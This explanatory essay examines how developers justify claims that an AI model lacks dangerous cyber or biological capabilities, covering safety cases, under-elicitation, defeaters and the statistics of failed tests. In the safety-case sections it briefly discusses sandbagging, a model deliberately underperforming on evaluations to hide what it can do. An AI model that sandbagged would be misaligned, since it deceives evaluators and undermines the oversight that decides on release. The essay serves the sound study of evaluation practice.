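# One Demonstrated Success Against Many Failed Tests: Weighing Evidence About Dangerous AI Capabilities

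## What an inability claim is and why evidence bears on it unequally

Before releasing a new model, the companies that build the most capable AI systems test it for dangerous abilities, such as finding security holes in the computers that run a power grid or guiding an amateur through making a biological weapon. If the model fails these tests, the company can argue for releasing it on the grounds that it cannot do these things, so nobody can use it to do them. But a test shows only what the model did under the conditions the testers tried. A long run of failures may therefore support the claim of inability only weakly, while one real success can overturn it.

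Such arguments belong in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Nuclear operators and aviation firms already write them. The developer prepares the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and someone with authority then decides whether to go ahead. The developer bears the burden of proof, because the reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise.

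Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the arguments a developer might make into four types, and illustrate them by asking why a robber will not steal a diamond:

- Inability: the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without restrictions. (The robber is an infant.)
- Control: the measures around the system stop it from causing one. (The robber is in jail.)
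- Trustworthiness: the system could cause one but reliably behaves well. (The robber does not steal.)
- Deference: a credible AI adviser vouches for the system. (The head of the security firm says the diamond is secure.)

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to start with inability arguments and move down the list as models grow more powerful. Inability claims remain relevant later, though. The UK AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* points out that anyone who uses capability tests to show a system is safe is making an inability argument, whether or not they write it down, and that arguments from safeguards usually contain some inability claims too.

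### From the top claim to a test score

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives such an argument for one danger, cyberattacks. The template concerns a hypothetical model and contains no real scores, but it sets out each step a developer would have to defend.

The top claim is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues divide it into a claim about novel attacks and a claim about conventional ones. They rely on monitoring after release for novel attacks, because nobody can write a test for an attack they haven't imagined. For conventional attacks, they claim that even without safeguards the system would not "uplift" attackers in any realistic setting, meaning it would not make them as effective as a more skilled class of attacker.

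That claim is still too broad to test, so Goemans and colleagues divide it into risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In their example, the attacker is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend, who wants to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that the system cannot help this person perform as well as a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience. They suggest starting with the easiest risk models, since a system that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

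Testers cannot let a model attack a real power grid, so they use a proxy task, which is a safe stand-in. The template uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which the tester hides a string of characters in a practice system and the solver can reach it only by finding or exploiting a flaw. One set of challenges tests finding flaws and another tests exploiting them. Testers should set the pass marks by measuring how people at each skill level score without the model's help.

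The developer then picks a test setting. The model might work alone, people might use it in a controlled experiment, or it might work under a human overseer who can add prompts and adjust its tools. The template follows the overseer version through to the final claim, that the system did not score above the apprentice baseline.

The next step up in the argument goes from "did not score above the baseline", which describes particular runs, to "the system cannot", which describes what the system is able to do. This step holds only with an extra premise, or side-claim, that there was no under-elicitation. Elicitation means bringing out what a model can do, with prompts, tools, computing budget and fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task). Under-elicitation is testing that brings out less than the model can do.

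Goemans and colleagues split the side-claim into two parts, one about prosaic under-elicitation and one about sandbagging. Prosaic under-elicitation means that the testers put in less effort or skill than the attacker in the risk model foreseeably would. Sandbagging means that the model deliberately underperforms, which they treated as hypothetical in 2024. They want testers to address prosaic under-elicitation by repeating rounds of prompting, fine-tuning and tool-building until further work brings little improvement, and by having the transcripts independently reviewed. Fine-tuning is also their main evidence against sandbagging. They assume, without providing evidence in the template, that these two failures cover all the important sources of under-elicitation.

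A further inference, from "cannot solve these challenges" to "cannot help attack real infrastructure", depends on how well the challenges represent real attacks. Even if the match were perfect, evaluators would still have to infer from a model's failure to solve the challenges that it cannot solve them.

### One way against every way

Let $W$ be the set of all ways someone could realistically use the model, where each way is a combination of prompt, tools, fine-tuning and computing budget. The claim that the model can achieve some dangerous result X is existential, meaning that at least one way in $W$ achieves X. The inability claim denies this, so it is a universal claim about every way in $W$. One success is enough to refute it, while a failure rules out only one way and leaves all the others open. The philosopher Karl Popper put this asymmetry at the centre of his account of science. Often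 a failure doesn't rule out even one way, because a model's answers vary from run to run and a prompt that fails once may work on the fiftieth attempt.

Scores behave in the same manner. Let the model's true capability $c$ be the highest score that any way in $W$ would produce, and let $b$ be the best score the testers found in the ways they tried. The testers' ways are some of the ways in $W$, so

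$$b \le c.$$

Every test result is therefore a lower bound, the least the model is known to be able to do, and this includes the bad results. Suppose that the danger begins at a score of $T$. If $b$ reaches $T$, then $c$ does too, and the inability claim is false. If $b$ falls short of $T$, then $c$ could lie on either side. An upper bound, the most the model could do, needs a further assumption, namely that the testers came within some gap $g$ of the truth:

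$$c \le b + g.$$

If $b + g$ is below $T$, inability follows. The template's side-claim is, in effect, that $g$ is close to zero. Goemans and colleagues also recommend conservative thresholds, which here means setting the pass mark low enough to leave room for an unmeasured $g$.

Programmers have long faced this problem. In his 1972 lecture *The Humble Programmer*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said that testing is very effective at showing that a program has bugs but "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence". He proposed building the program together with a mathematical proof that it is correct. The template contains no such proof about the model, so it has to rely on tests.

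Hillel Wayne discusses an exception to Dijkstra's remark in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*. If a function accepts only a finite set of inputs, a tester can try them all, and finding no failures then proves that there are no bugs. But trying every input quickly becomes impractical. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ possible inputs, and a computer that checked a billion of them every second would need almost 600 years to finish. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word-pieces can receive $10^{100}$ different prompts that are just twenty pieces long. Fine-tuning adds a difficulty that Dijkstra's example lacks, because it changes the program itself, and the inability claim has to cover the changed versions too.

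Clymer and colleagues reach the same conclusion about AI tests. A developer can easily show that a system has a dangerous capability by having it perform a range of proxy tasks. Showing that a system lacks one is harder because careful prompting can sometimes greatly improve performance, and more advanced systems might hide what they can do.

The structure of the argument adds to the imbalance, because the template is a chain in which every link has to hold. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examined a seven-component fragment of the template, taken from the branch on monitoring for novel attacks, and found that 95% confidence in the whole fragment required about 99.3% confidence in each component. This figure assumes that the components are independent, and a case with several separate lines of support for the same claim would need less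 confidence in each. But the branch that runs through the tests is also a chain, so a critic can defeat it by breaking any one link.

### Contradicting a claim and weakening its support

Safety engineers use the word defeater for a reason to doubt a claim in a safety case or the step that leads to it. Some defeaters weaken a claim more than others. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), which sets out a method for building safety cases, distinguishes rebutting defeaters, where evidence contradicts a claim, from undercutting defeaters, where the evidence is too weak to justify the confidence the claim requires. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) reserves "undercutting" for faults in the inference and uses "undermining" for faults in the evidence itself. Goodenough's example of undercutting is the inference that a system works because it passed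 its tests, which holds "unless tests missed important conditions".

A suspicion of under-elicitation fits that example closely. The model really did fail, so the score is correct, but the failure may not show an inability. (If the grading software had marked correct answers as wrong, the score would be false and the defeater would be undermining.) The suspicion is not far-fetched, since Goemans and colleagues list among their own defeaters the chance that evaluators, under commercial pressure, will choose tasks that the system does badly on.

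A positive report is a report, not yet checked, that the model succeeded. If the report is true and the success falls within the terms of the inability claim, the claim is false.

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) gives rules for tracking this. A claim in their system can be true, false or unsupported. An "exact" defeater states the negation of the claim it attacks, and if it holds up, the claim becomes false. Any other defeater that holds up leaves the claim unsupported. A defeater that nobody has investigated, exact or not, also leaves the claim unsupported. Barrett and colleagues, who apply these rules to the cyber template, note that an unsupported claim leaves every claim above it unsupported, including the top-level one.

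At first, a positive report has the same formal effect as a suspicion of under-elicitation. Either one leaves the inability claim unsupported until someone investigates. If checkers reproduce the success and rule out error, the claim is false, and no further testing will restore it. If they find instead that the original tests were too weak, the claim stays unsupported, but the developer can try to rescue it with better tests. If either worry proves unfounded, the claim has the same support as before. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the reasons and assumptions behind each defeater, especially one that the developer dismisses, so that reviewers can check the dismissal.

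Disproving a premise of an inability argument also does not disprove its conclusion. If a model solves the capture-the-flag challenges, the claim that it cannot solve them is false, but the claim that it cannot help an amateur attack real infrastructure is only unsupported. The template's argument was that a model that fails the proxy task is safe in the world. Inferring that a model is dangerous because it succeeds on the proxy would be the fallacy of denying the antecedent, which takes "if A then B" and concludes "if not A then not B". Bloomfield and colleagues do not allow that inference for this reason. A developer whose model has solved the challenges has lost an argument for safety, but a critic who claims that the model is dangerous still has to give an argument for that claim.

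### Strong failures and mistaken successes

Failed tests never prove that a model lacks a capability, but they can be strong evidence, depending largely on how badly the model fails. Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring a margin of safety by testing easier versions of the dangerous task and its component parts. They give GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, as an example of a system unlikely to cause a catastrophe. If a model fails at even the simplest component of an attack, the inability claim can be false only if the testers missed an enormous amount. The margin shrinks as models improve, so the AI Security Institute says that confidence in an inability argument should fall as test results approach the danger threshold. Researchers disagree about whether such reasoning can ever establish a true upper bound on a model's capabilities.

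A reported success can be mistaken. Goodenough lists showing that "the reported error is not an error" as one proper response to counter-evidence. In a capability test, the model may have found a published solution online, the human overseer may have supplied the crucial step, or the grader may have accepted a wrong answer. In each case, the report looks like the single instance needed to refute a universal claim, but no such instance occurred.

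## How to word the claim so that a single success can be judged against it

Suppose a developer states in a safety case that its model cannot carry out cyberattacks. A security consultant with ten years' experience then spends $20,000 on computing time, and on the 900th attempt the model breaks into a practice network. The developer replies that the claim covered only amateurs with small budgets, while a critic replies that it covered any user with any budget. The wording allows both readings, so the two sides can agree on every fact about the break-in and still disagree about whether it refutes the claim.

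To prevent this, the developer has to fix six things before testing starts:

- The task, and what counts as success at it. "Cyberattack" covers everything from solving a practice puzzle to shutting down a power station.
- The actor, including the skills and equipment that person already has.
- The help and tools allowed, such as internet access, specialist software, advice from other people and fine-tuned copies of the model.
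- The money and the number of attempts.
- The success rate that matters.
- The period covered. Better tools can make an old model more useful, so a claim that holds in January may be false by December.

Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, show how to derive most of these from the decision that the test will inform. In their example, an official has to decide whether to allow an AI system to be deployed, considering only the next year and her own jurisdiction. She worries about software developers who work inside critical infrastructure and have no security training. These insiders can already program and already know the site, so the test doesn't need to check whether the model could teach them either. They don't know how to move from one computer to others on the same network, so that becomes the task. One possible threshold is doing it with a high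 probability of escaping standard security software. Gekker and colleagues want experts to agree on the threshold while they design the test, because a dispute is much more damaging once the results are in.

The claim should define "the model." Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, identify a language model with its architecture and trained parameters, and treat prompts, sampling settings and outside tools as conditions of the test. They would count a system that chains many model calls together in complicated software as a new model. On that definition, a developer could truthfully say that "the model" cannot hack computer systems even if a product built on it regularly does. The claim should therefore name the software as well as the model.

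### Three things "cannot" might mean

A developer who writes that a model cannot produce a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a security flaw) might mean that the model never produces one, that it does not produce one reliably, or that it does not enable a particular actor to achieve a particular outcome.

One genuine success refutes the claim that the model never performs the task. But almost no developer could defend that claim, because taken literally it is false even of a model that produces random text. Harding and Sharadin imagine such a model, called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every word-piece at random from its vocabulary. UNIFORM has some chance of producing any text, including a working exploit. If the exploit is 200 pieces long and the vocabulary has 100,000 pieces, the chance is one in $10^{1000}$, which is negligible but not zero.

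The claim that the model does not succeed reliably is usually compatible with a single success. If "reliably" means more than half the time, the claim can still be true after one success in ten attempts. But it may not be reassuring, since an attacker might need only one success.

A safety case usually needs the claim about an actor and an outcome, and a success refutes that claim only if the actor, the limits and the outcome all match. The consultant's break-in shows that the model sometimes succeeds, but not that an amateur with $1,000 could do the same or that the method would work on a real power grid. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an essay from a Washington think tank, compares the actor's existing resources to a partly built ladder and the harmful outcome to a gate at some height. AI can add rungs, but the actor can cause the harm only if the ladder then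 reaches the gate.

An actor can also succeed where the model alone fails, and testing only the model would miss this. Harding and Sharadin point out that inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware using a model that cannot create it by itself.

### Ability or fluke

Philosophers have long disagreed about what a single performance proves. In Anthony Kenny's example, a hopeless darts player hits the bullseye once in a lifetime and cannot repeat it. Kenny denied that the player has the ability to hit it. J. L. Austin described the reverse case, a golfer who is able to hole a short putt but misses it. Still, it sounds odd to say that someone was unable to do what they have just done. Harding and Sharadin attribute this oddness to a second sense of "can", meaning only that the circumstances left the result open. In that sense the darts player could hit the bullseye, and UNIFORM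 could write an exploit.

Their example is Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. He may judge one vase correctly by guessing, and he may have the ability even if he misjudges some vases in bad light. If he judges a hundred correctly, he may have memorised the labels, or he may be sorting the vases by their condition, which happens to match whether they are genuine.

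To handle all three problems, they propose that a model has an ability if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". By "tries" they mean only that aiming at the task best explains its output. One test is to vary the input. A model told to answer 57 to every question gives the right answer when asked for 23 + 34. If 23 is changed to 24, it still answers 57, so it was not adding.

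This is a good account of what it means to understand a task, but it is stricter than a safety case should be. A person can use a working exploit just as well whether the model memorised it or invented it. Harding and Sharadin partly allow for this. They note that any success may be a concern for some harmful capabilities, so the required reliability depends on the capability. They also accept that a model which only repeats its training data can have an ability specific to a setting with no unfamiliar questions.

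Machine-learning researchers have their own reasons for discounting rare successes. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks by the model's probability of solving them into those that are practically impossible for it, those it solves reliably, and those in between. The paper sets its threshold for capability high enough to exclude "lucky guesses" and concentrates on the two extremes. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern over many similar test items, so no single result, good or bad, can establish one or rule it out. These approaches make sense for deciding what to train a model on next, but for misuse the tasks in between matter a great deal. Unlike Kenny's darts player, who cannot get another lifetime of throws, a user whose model succeeds once in a hundred attempts can run a hundred more.

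### When rare success is enough

Let $p$ be the chance that one attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent, all $k$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

For $p = 1\%$, the chance of at least one success is 63% in 100 independent attempts and 99.3% in 500. A developer could truthfully report that a model fails 99% of the time, yet an attacker who makes 500 attempts would be almost certain to succeed. A success rate therefore means little in an inability claim unless the claim also states the number of attempts.

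Independence is a strong assumption, because failures often share a cause. Suppose the model succeeds on 2% of attempts against half of all targets and never succeeds against the other half. Its average is still 1%, but 500 attempts against a randomly chosen target now give a 50% chance of at least one success instead of 99.3%. Shared causes of failure protect a particular target more than the world as a whole, since an attacker who doesn't care which system he breaks into can switch to another.

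The formula also gives only the chance that a success is somewhere in the pile. The user still has to find it. For an exploit this is often easy: run it against a copy of the target and see whether it works. If each attempt costs $a$ and each check costs $v$, the average cost of a success is

$$\frac{a+v}{p}.$$

If each attempt costs $2, each check costs ten cents and 1% of attempts succeed, finding one success costs $210 on average. If each check requires a $5,000 laboratory experiment, it costs about $500,000, not counting the time. A user who cannot check outputs at all has to pick one blindly, so the chance of picking a good one stays at 1% however many the model produces. A failed attempt can also rule out a second one, for example by alerting the defenders of a live network to an intrusion.

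CSIS says AI has advanced faster in cybersecurity than in biology partly because developers can most readily train models on skills that are easy to check. The difficulty of checking in biology shows up in tests that Anthropic describes in its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (the testing report it published with the model). The model gave yield and dose figures that proved to be guesses. Users who knew how to challenge it tended to catch such errors, while others carried them into their plans.

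But this distinction does not always follow the boundary between the two fields. CSIS also describes researchers who used AI to generate thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They synthesised and tested nearly 300 and recovered 16 that worked, or about 5%. That rate was enough for a specialist team with a laboratory, but a novice with the same list would have had no way to find the 16. The success rate that matters therefore depends on the actor, and a claim is incomplete unless it specifies both.

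### Anthropic's two weapons thresholds

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which the company has to strengthen its protections. Two of these thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report assesses its models against both, and the Mythos 5.1 system card gives the wording of the two thresholds.

A model meets CB-1, which covers known weapons, if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". A model meets CB-2, which covers novel weapons, if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing them. Anthropic explains this to mean that a well-resourced team could use the model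 for the whole job, from design to deployment, instead of having to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists.

| Part of the claim | CB-1 | CB-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Make or obtain, and deploy, a known weapon | Design and deploy a novel weapon |
| Actor | People with basic technical training | A well-resourced team lacking a top specialist |
| Help and tools | The model; no other limits | The model; no other limits |
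| Money and attempts | No figure | "Well-resourced"; no figure |
| Success rate | "Significantly help"; no figure | "Could accomplish"; no figure |
| Period | No end date | No end date |

The task and the actor are fairly clear, but the rest is unspecified. These gaps matter little for CB-1 at present, because Anthropic no longer claims that Mythos 5.1 falls short of that threshold. The company finds it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether the model passes, and applies the protections as if it does. But Anthropic does claim that the model falls short of CB-2, citing weak novel ideas, poor strategic judgment and mistakes that take expertise to catch.

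One of Anthropic's exercises shows how hard it would be to judge a single success against CB-2. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence of crops against an engineered pathogen. Two teams had a specialist in plant disease and three had a general microbiologist. The best generalist team outscored one of the specialist teams on every measure. If "functionally substitute" meant beating one specialist once, that result would count. Anthropic interprets it more cautiously because the specialists did slightly better overall and spotted technical problems that the model had missed. That caution is reasonable, since there were only five teams, the exercise was done on paper, and the specialists were not world-leading. But the threshold does not specify how many wins would count as substitution, or which experts they would have to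 be against.

In an automated test relevant to CB-1, the model had to design DNA fragments that would get past screening by companies that make DNA to order. It met all five criteria for one of ten pathogens. Anthropic had set its "low concern" level at all ten, and concluded that its models "are not reliably successful at this task". That conclusion addresses reliability, but an attacker might need only one pathogen. Anthropic also gives a better reason for discounting the single pass, which is that the automatic grader accepts some designs that would not work.

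The budget also matters. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2. But it notes that on an RNA design task the model was limited to one million tokens (word-pieces), worth about $50, and estimates that the human participants had two to ten times the resources. CB-2 concerns a well-resourced team, so a $50 attempt is weak evidence of what such a team could get out of the model.

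Anthropic also revised the wording of its novel-weapons threshold on 26 May 2026, with the stated aim of tracking the threat more closely, according to its policy change log (Anthropic, 2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the threshold used to cover a model that could "significantly help" threat actors. In June, Anthropic judged that its new model Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, but also that without safeguards it "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". These two findings are consistent under the new wording, but under the old wording the second looks very much like a refutation of the first.

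The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts that developers must sometimes relax their rules, but wants a much higher bar for doing so, especially when a model is about to cross a threshold. He also worries that the new version covers only one route to a novel weapon. Substitution for a specialist may well be the better measure of danger, but it is harder for any single success to meet, because someone has to show what the team could have done without the model. Anthropic restricted Mythos 5's help with sensitive biology even though it judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes official levels between the two thresholds so that outsiders can follow such decisions.

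### A vague claim rewritten

"The model cannot help amateurs hack critical infrastructure" leaves almost everything open. With the attacker from the cyber template described earlier, and otherwise invented figures, a testable version might read:

> Until 30 June 2027, a person with a data analyst's skills and no security training, working alone with this model, has less than a 10% chance of producing a working exploit for a previously unknown flaw in any of the 20 industrial control products on the attached list. The person may spend up to $1,000 and four weeks, make up to 500 attempts, and use the internet, any publicly available tools or prompts, and versions of the model without safeguards or with fine-tuning that fits the budget. An exploit works if it takes control of a fully updated copy of the product three times in a row.

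The 10% applies to the whole campaign of 500 attempts. If the attempts are independent, the formula gives a limit of about 0.021% per attempt, or roughly one success in 4,700 attempts. A limit of 1% per attempt would have been almost fifty times too high.

The consultant's break-in does not refute this claim, because the consultant had more skill, spent more money and made more attempts than the claim allows. But if the consultant publishes the prompt that worked, it becomes one of the amateur's permitted tools, and the developer has to test the claim again with it.

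Because the limit is 10% and not zero, a test campaign could succeed by luck even if the claim is true. The developer should therefore state in advance what it will do after one success. A simple rule is to run one campaign and withdraw the claim if it produces a confirmed success. If the claim is true, the developer has less than a 10% chance of withdrawing it wrongly. Over 20 independent campaigns that chance could approach 88%, so the developer also has to set the number of campaigns in advance.

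## How to calculate what a run of failures is worth

The claim about industrial control products is that an amateur has less than a 10% chance of success in a campaign of 500 attempts. Suppose the developer runs one campaign and the amateur fails. If the true chance of success were 50%, the amateur would still fail half the time, so one failed campaign is very weak evidence for a 10% limit. To support the limit with the usual 95% confidence, the developer needs 29 failed campaigns in a row, which means 29 data analysts working for up to four weeks each.

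### The rule of three

The figure of 29 comes from asking how likely the failures would be if the claim were false. With a success rate of $p$ per trial, the chance that $n$ independent trials all fail is again $(1-p)^n$. At $p = 10\%$, this drops below 5% at the 29th trial. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives an upper bound for any number of failures:

$$p_{\max} = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

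The approximation, known as the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. It became well known in medicine through a 1983 paper by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, advised surgeons to remember it whenever someone reports a complication rate of zero. They recommend it for more than 30 trials. For ten trials, it gives an upper bound of 30%, while the exact bound is 26%.

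*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the exact formula to AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. If a model gives no harmful answer to any of them, the 95% upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or about one in 174. Fifty trials with no harmful answers would lower the bound only to 5.8%. A model that answers harmfully 1% of the time has a 60% chance of giving no harmful answers in 50 trials.

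The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, a run of failures this long would have less than a 5% chance of occurring. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound, which would depend on how plausible different rates were before the test.

The bound is also a poor substitute for an estimate. A developer who sees no success in ten trials of one capability and none in 520 trials of another gets bounds of 26% and 0.57%. Ranking the two by their bounds would make the first look 45 times as dangerous, when the only known difference is the amount of testing. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper bounds chosen out of caution can cause this kind of error when people reuse them in later predictions or decisions.

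The bound applies only to the conditions of the test. Kaur points out that a model could cause harm only when it gets a kind of request that real users almost always make but the test almost never includes. A null result would then put no limit on harm in real use.

### Comparing two success rates

A developer can use the likelihood ratio to work out how far a null result should shift belief. The ratio is how many times more probable a result is under one hypothesis than under another. Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it.

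Kaur compares a higher, unacceptable success rate $p_1$ with a lower, acceptable one $p_0$. All $n$ trials fail with probability $(1-p_1)^n$ under the first and $(1-p_0)^n$ under the second, so the likelihood ratio of a null result is

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^n.$$

Kaur usually sets the lower rate at half the higher one. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, each failure multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.99/0.995, or about 0.995. One failure therefore barely changes the odds, but 138 failures halve them. The table gives her figures for the number of failed trials a developer needs.

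| Higher success rate | To halve the odds | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The shift the developer needs depends on how much worse one mistake would be than the other. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the odds start even, the null result has to cut the odds by a factor of 100. That takes 915 trials at 1% but more than 92,000 at 0.01%. Kaur uses 100,000 independent trials as an illustrative limit on feasibility, and concludes that for the rarest harms developers should stop building larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

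### Setting the number of trials

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026) treats this question as a test of whether the true success rate is below a stated threshold. It finds that several widely cited evaluations reporting no dangerous capability were too small to show that the success rate was below the thresholds their policy claims implied.

Kaur's figures show how large such a shortfall can be. At a true rate of 0.1%, a model would get through all of AdvBench without a harmful answer 59% of the time. It would get through StrongREJECT, a set of 313 prompts, 73% of the time. Bringing that chance below 5% takes 2,995 trials. At a rate of 1% it takes only 299, and seven of the eight test suites she examined are large enough. (Several of these suites check whether a model refuses, so a pass on them is not evidence of inability in the first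 place.)

A developer who tests many capabilities needs more trials for each. If 20 capabilities all have true rates exactly at the threshold, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing its capability, the chance of wrongly clearing at least one is 64%, assuming the tests are independent. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi give corrections for this. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of capabilities. With 20 capabilities, the error rate for each becomes 0.25%, so the rule of three becomes a rule of six and the number of failures required doubles.

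Deciding when to stop testing as results come in also causes errors. If the threshold is 1%, a developer could claim that a model's success rate is below it after no successes in 299 trials, or after one success in 473. Used alone, either test has an error rate just under 5%. But a developer who plans to stop at 299 trials, and then continues to 473 if one success turns up, will wrongly clear a model at the threshold about 7.6% of the time, and every further extension raises that rate.

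Sequential tests are designed to allow early stopping. In the test Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use, the tester sets two boundaries in advance, updates the likelihood ratio after every trial, and stops when the ratio crosses either boundary. When the capability is absent, this test needs up to 40% fewer trials on average for the same guarantees.

In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) address the related question of how likely the next run is to show a previously unseen kind of failure. Ecologists ask the same question about undiscovered species. Li and colleagues calculate an upper bound on this probability that remains valid whenever the developer decides to stop testing, even if the developer checks it after every run. Their basic method assumes that test inputs come from the same distribution as real use.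 This assumption suits accidents, such as a coding agent deleting a database, better than attacks, because attackers deliberately search for unusual inputs.

### When one success favours the safer hypothesis

In the two-rate comparison, a single success can be weaker evidence than a null result. Suppose 520 trials produce exactly one harmful answer. The likelihood ratio is then

$$\Lambda_1 = \frac{p_1}{p_0}\left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^{n-1}.$$

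For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 1.54, so one harmful answer raises the odds of the higher rate by about half. A null result has a ratio of 0.77 and lowers those odds by about a quarter. On the logarithmic scale that Kaur uses, the harmful answer here is 1.7 times as strong as the null result.

Kaur calculates that the two results carry equal weight when the higher of the two rates being compared is 0.133%, and that the null result carries more weight above this crossing rate. When the lower rate is half the higher one, the crossing rate is about $0.7/n$, so it falls as the test grows.

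If the higher rate is 0.267%, twice the crossing rate, one harmful answer is no evidence either way. Above that, it favours the lower rate. For example, rates of 1% and 0.5% give an expected 5.2 and 2.6 harmful answers in 520 trials. One is below both but much closer to 2.6, so it cuts the odds of the higher rate about sevenfold. No harmful answers would cut them about fourteenfold.

Kaur correctly describes the null result at 1% as carrying 1.4 times the evidence of a single harmful answer, but both results favour the safer hypothesis. A null result outweighs evidence of danger only between 0.133% and 0.267%. At 0.2%, for example, a null result divides the odds by 1.7 and one harmful answer multiplies them by 1.2.

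None of this supports a claim that the model cannot produce the harmful answer, because both of Kaur's hypotheses assume that it sometimes does. They differ only on how often.

### Capable or incapable

Kaur treats whether a model can produce an output at all as a separate comparison. She says a null result has a likelihood ratio of about 1 in this comparison "whatever n is", because a capable model whose successes were rare would also nearly always produce a null result.

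As a statement about every $n$, this is wrong. If an incapable model never succeeds and a capable one succeeds with probability $p$ per trial, the likelihood ratio of a null result is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}.$$

The ratio stays near 1 only while $np$, the number of successes expected from a capable model, is small. With 520 trials and a success rate of 0.001%, $np$ is 0.005 and the ratio is 0.995, so the null result is nearly worthless, as Kaur says. With a rate of 1%, $np$ is 5.2 and the ratio is 0.005, which divides the odds of capability by 186. At $np = 3$ the ratio is 0.05, which matches the rule of three.

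A better defence of her remark is that by "capable" she means capable under some elicitation procedure, possibly one the testers did not use. A model could then be capable and still have a success rate of zero under the procedure they used, in which case the likelihood ratio is 1 however many trials they run. The developer usually doesn't know whether the procedure can bring out the capability, so it has to allow for both possibilities.

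She is also right that nobody should compare a likelihood ratio from one comparison with a likelihood ratio from another. In the example above, doing so would make a single harmful answer look like evidence about 18 times as strong as a null result, when the correct factor was 1.7.

### Why the chance of capability stops at 7%

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has a dangerous capability. If the model has it, there is a 30% chance that the testing method cannot bring it out, and then every trial fails. If the method can bring it out, each trial independently has a 10% chance of succeeding. A model without the capability never succeeds. These numbers are invented to illustrate how repeated failures change the 20% estimate.

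The probability that a capable model fails all $n$ trials is

$$0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.9^n.$$

An incapable model fails them all with probability 1, so this expression is also the likelihood ratio of the null result. After ten failures it is 0.544, and Bayes' rule gives the new chance of capability:

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.544}{0.2 \times 0.544 + 0.8} \approx 12\%.$$

| Failed trials | Chance of capability | The same, if the method were certain to work |
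|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 12% | 8% |
| 20 | 8.8% | 2.9% |
| 50 | 7.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 7.0% | under 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 7.0% | effectively zero |

The likelihood ratio can never fall below 0.3, so the chance that the model is capable can never fall below 7%. The first ten failures lower that chance by eight percentage points, and the last 900 lower it by less than a thousandth of a point. By the hundredth failure, the developer has almost ruled out the possibility that the model has the capability and the method can elicit it. Almost all of the remaining 7% is the chance that the model is capable but the method doesn't work on it, and repeating the method cannot reduce that.

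If the developer needs the chance of capability to be below 5%, this method will never be enough. Reducing the method's chance of missing the capability to 15% would lower the floor to 3.6%.

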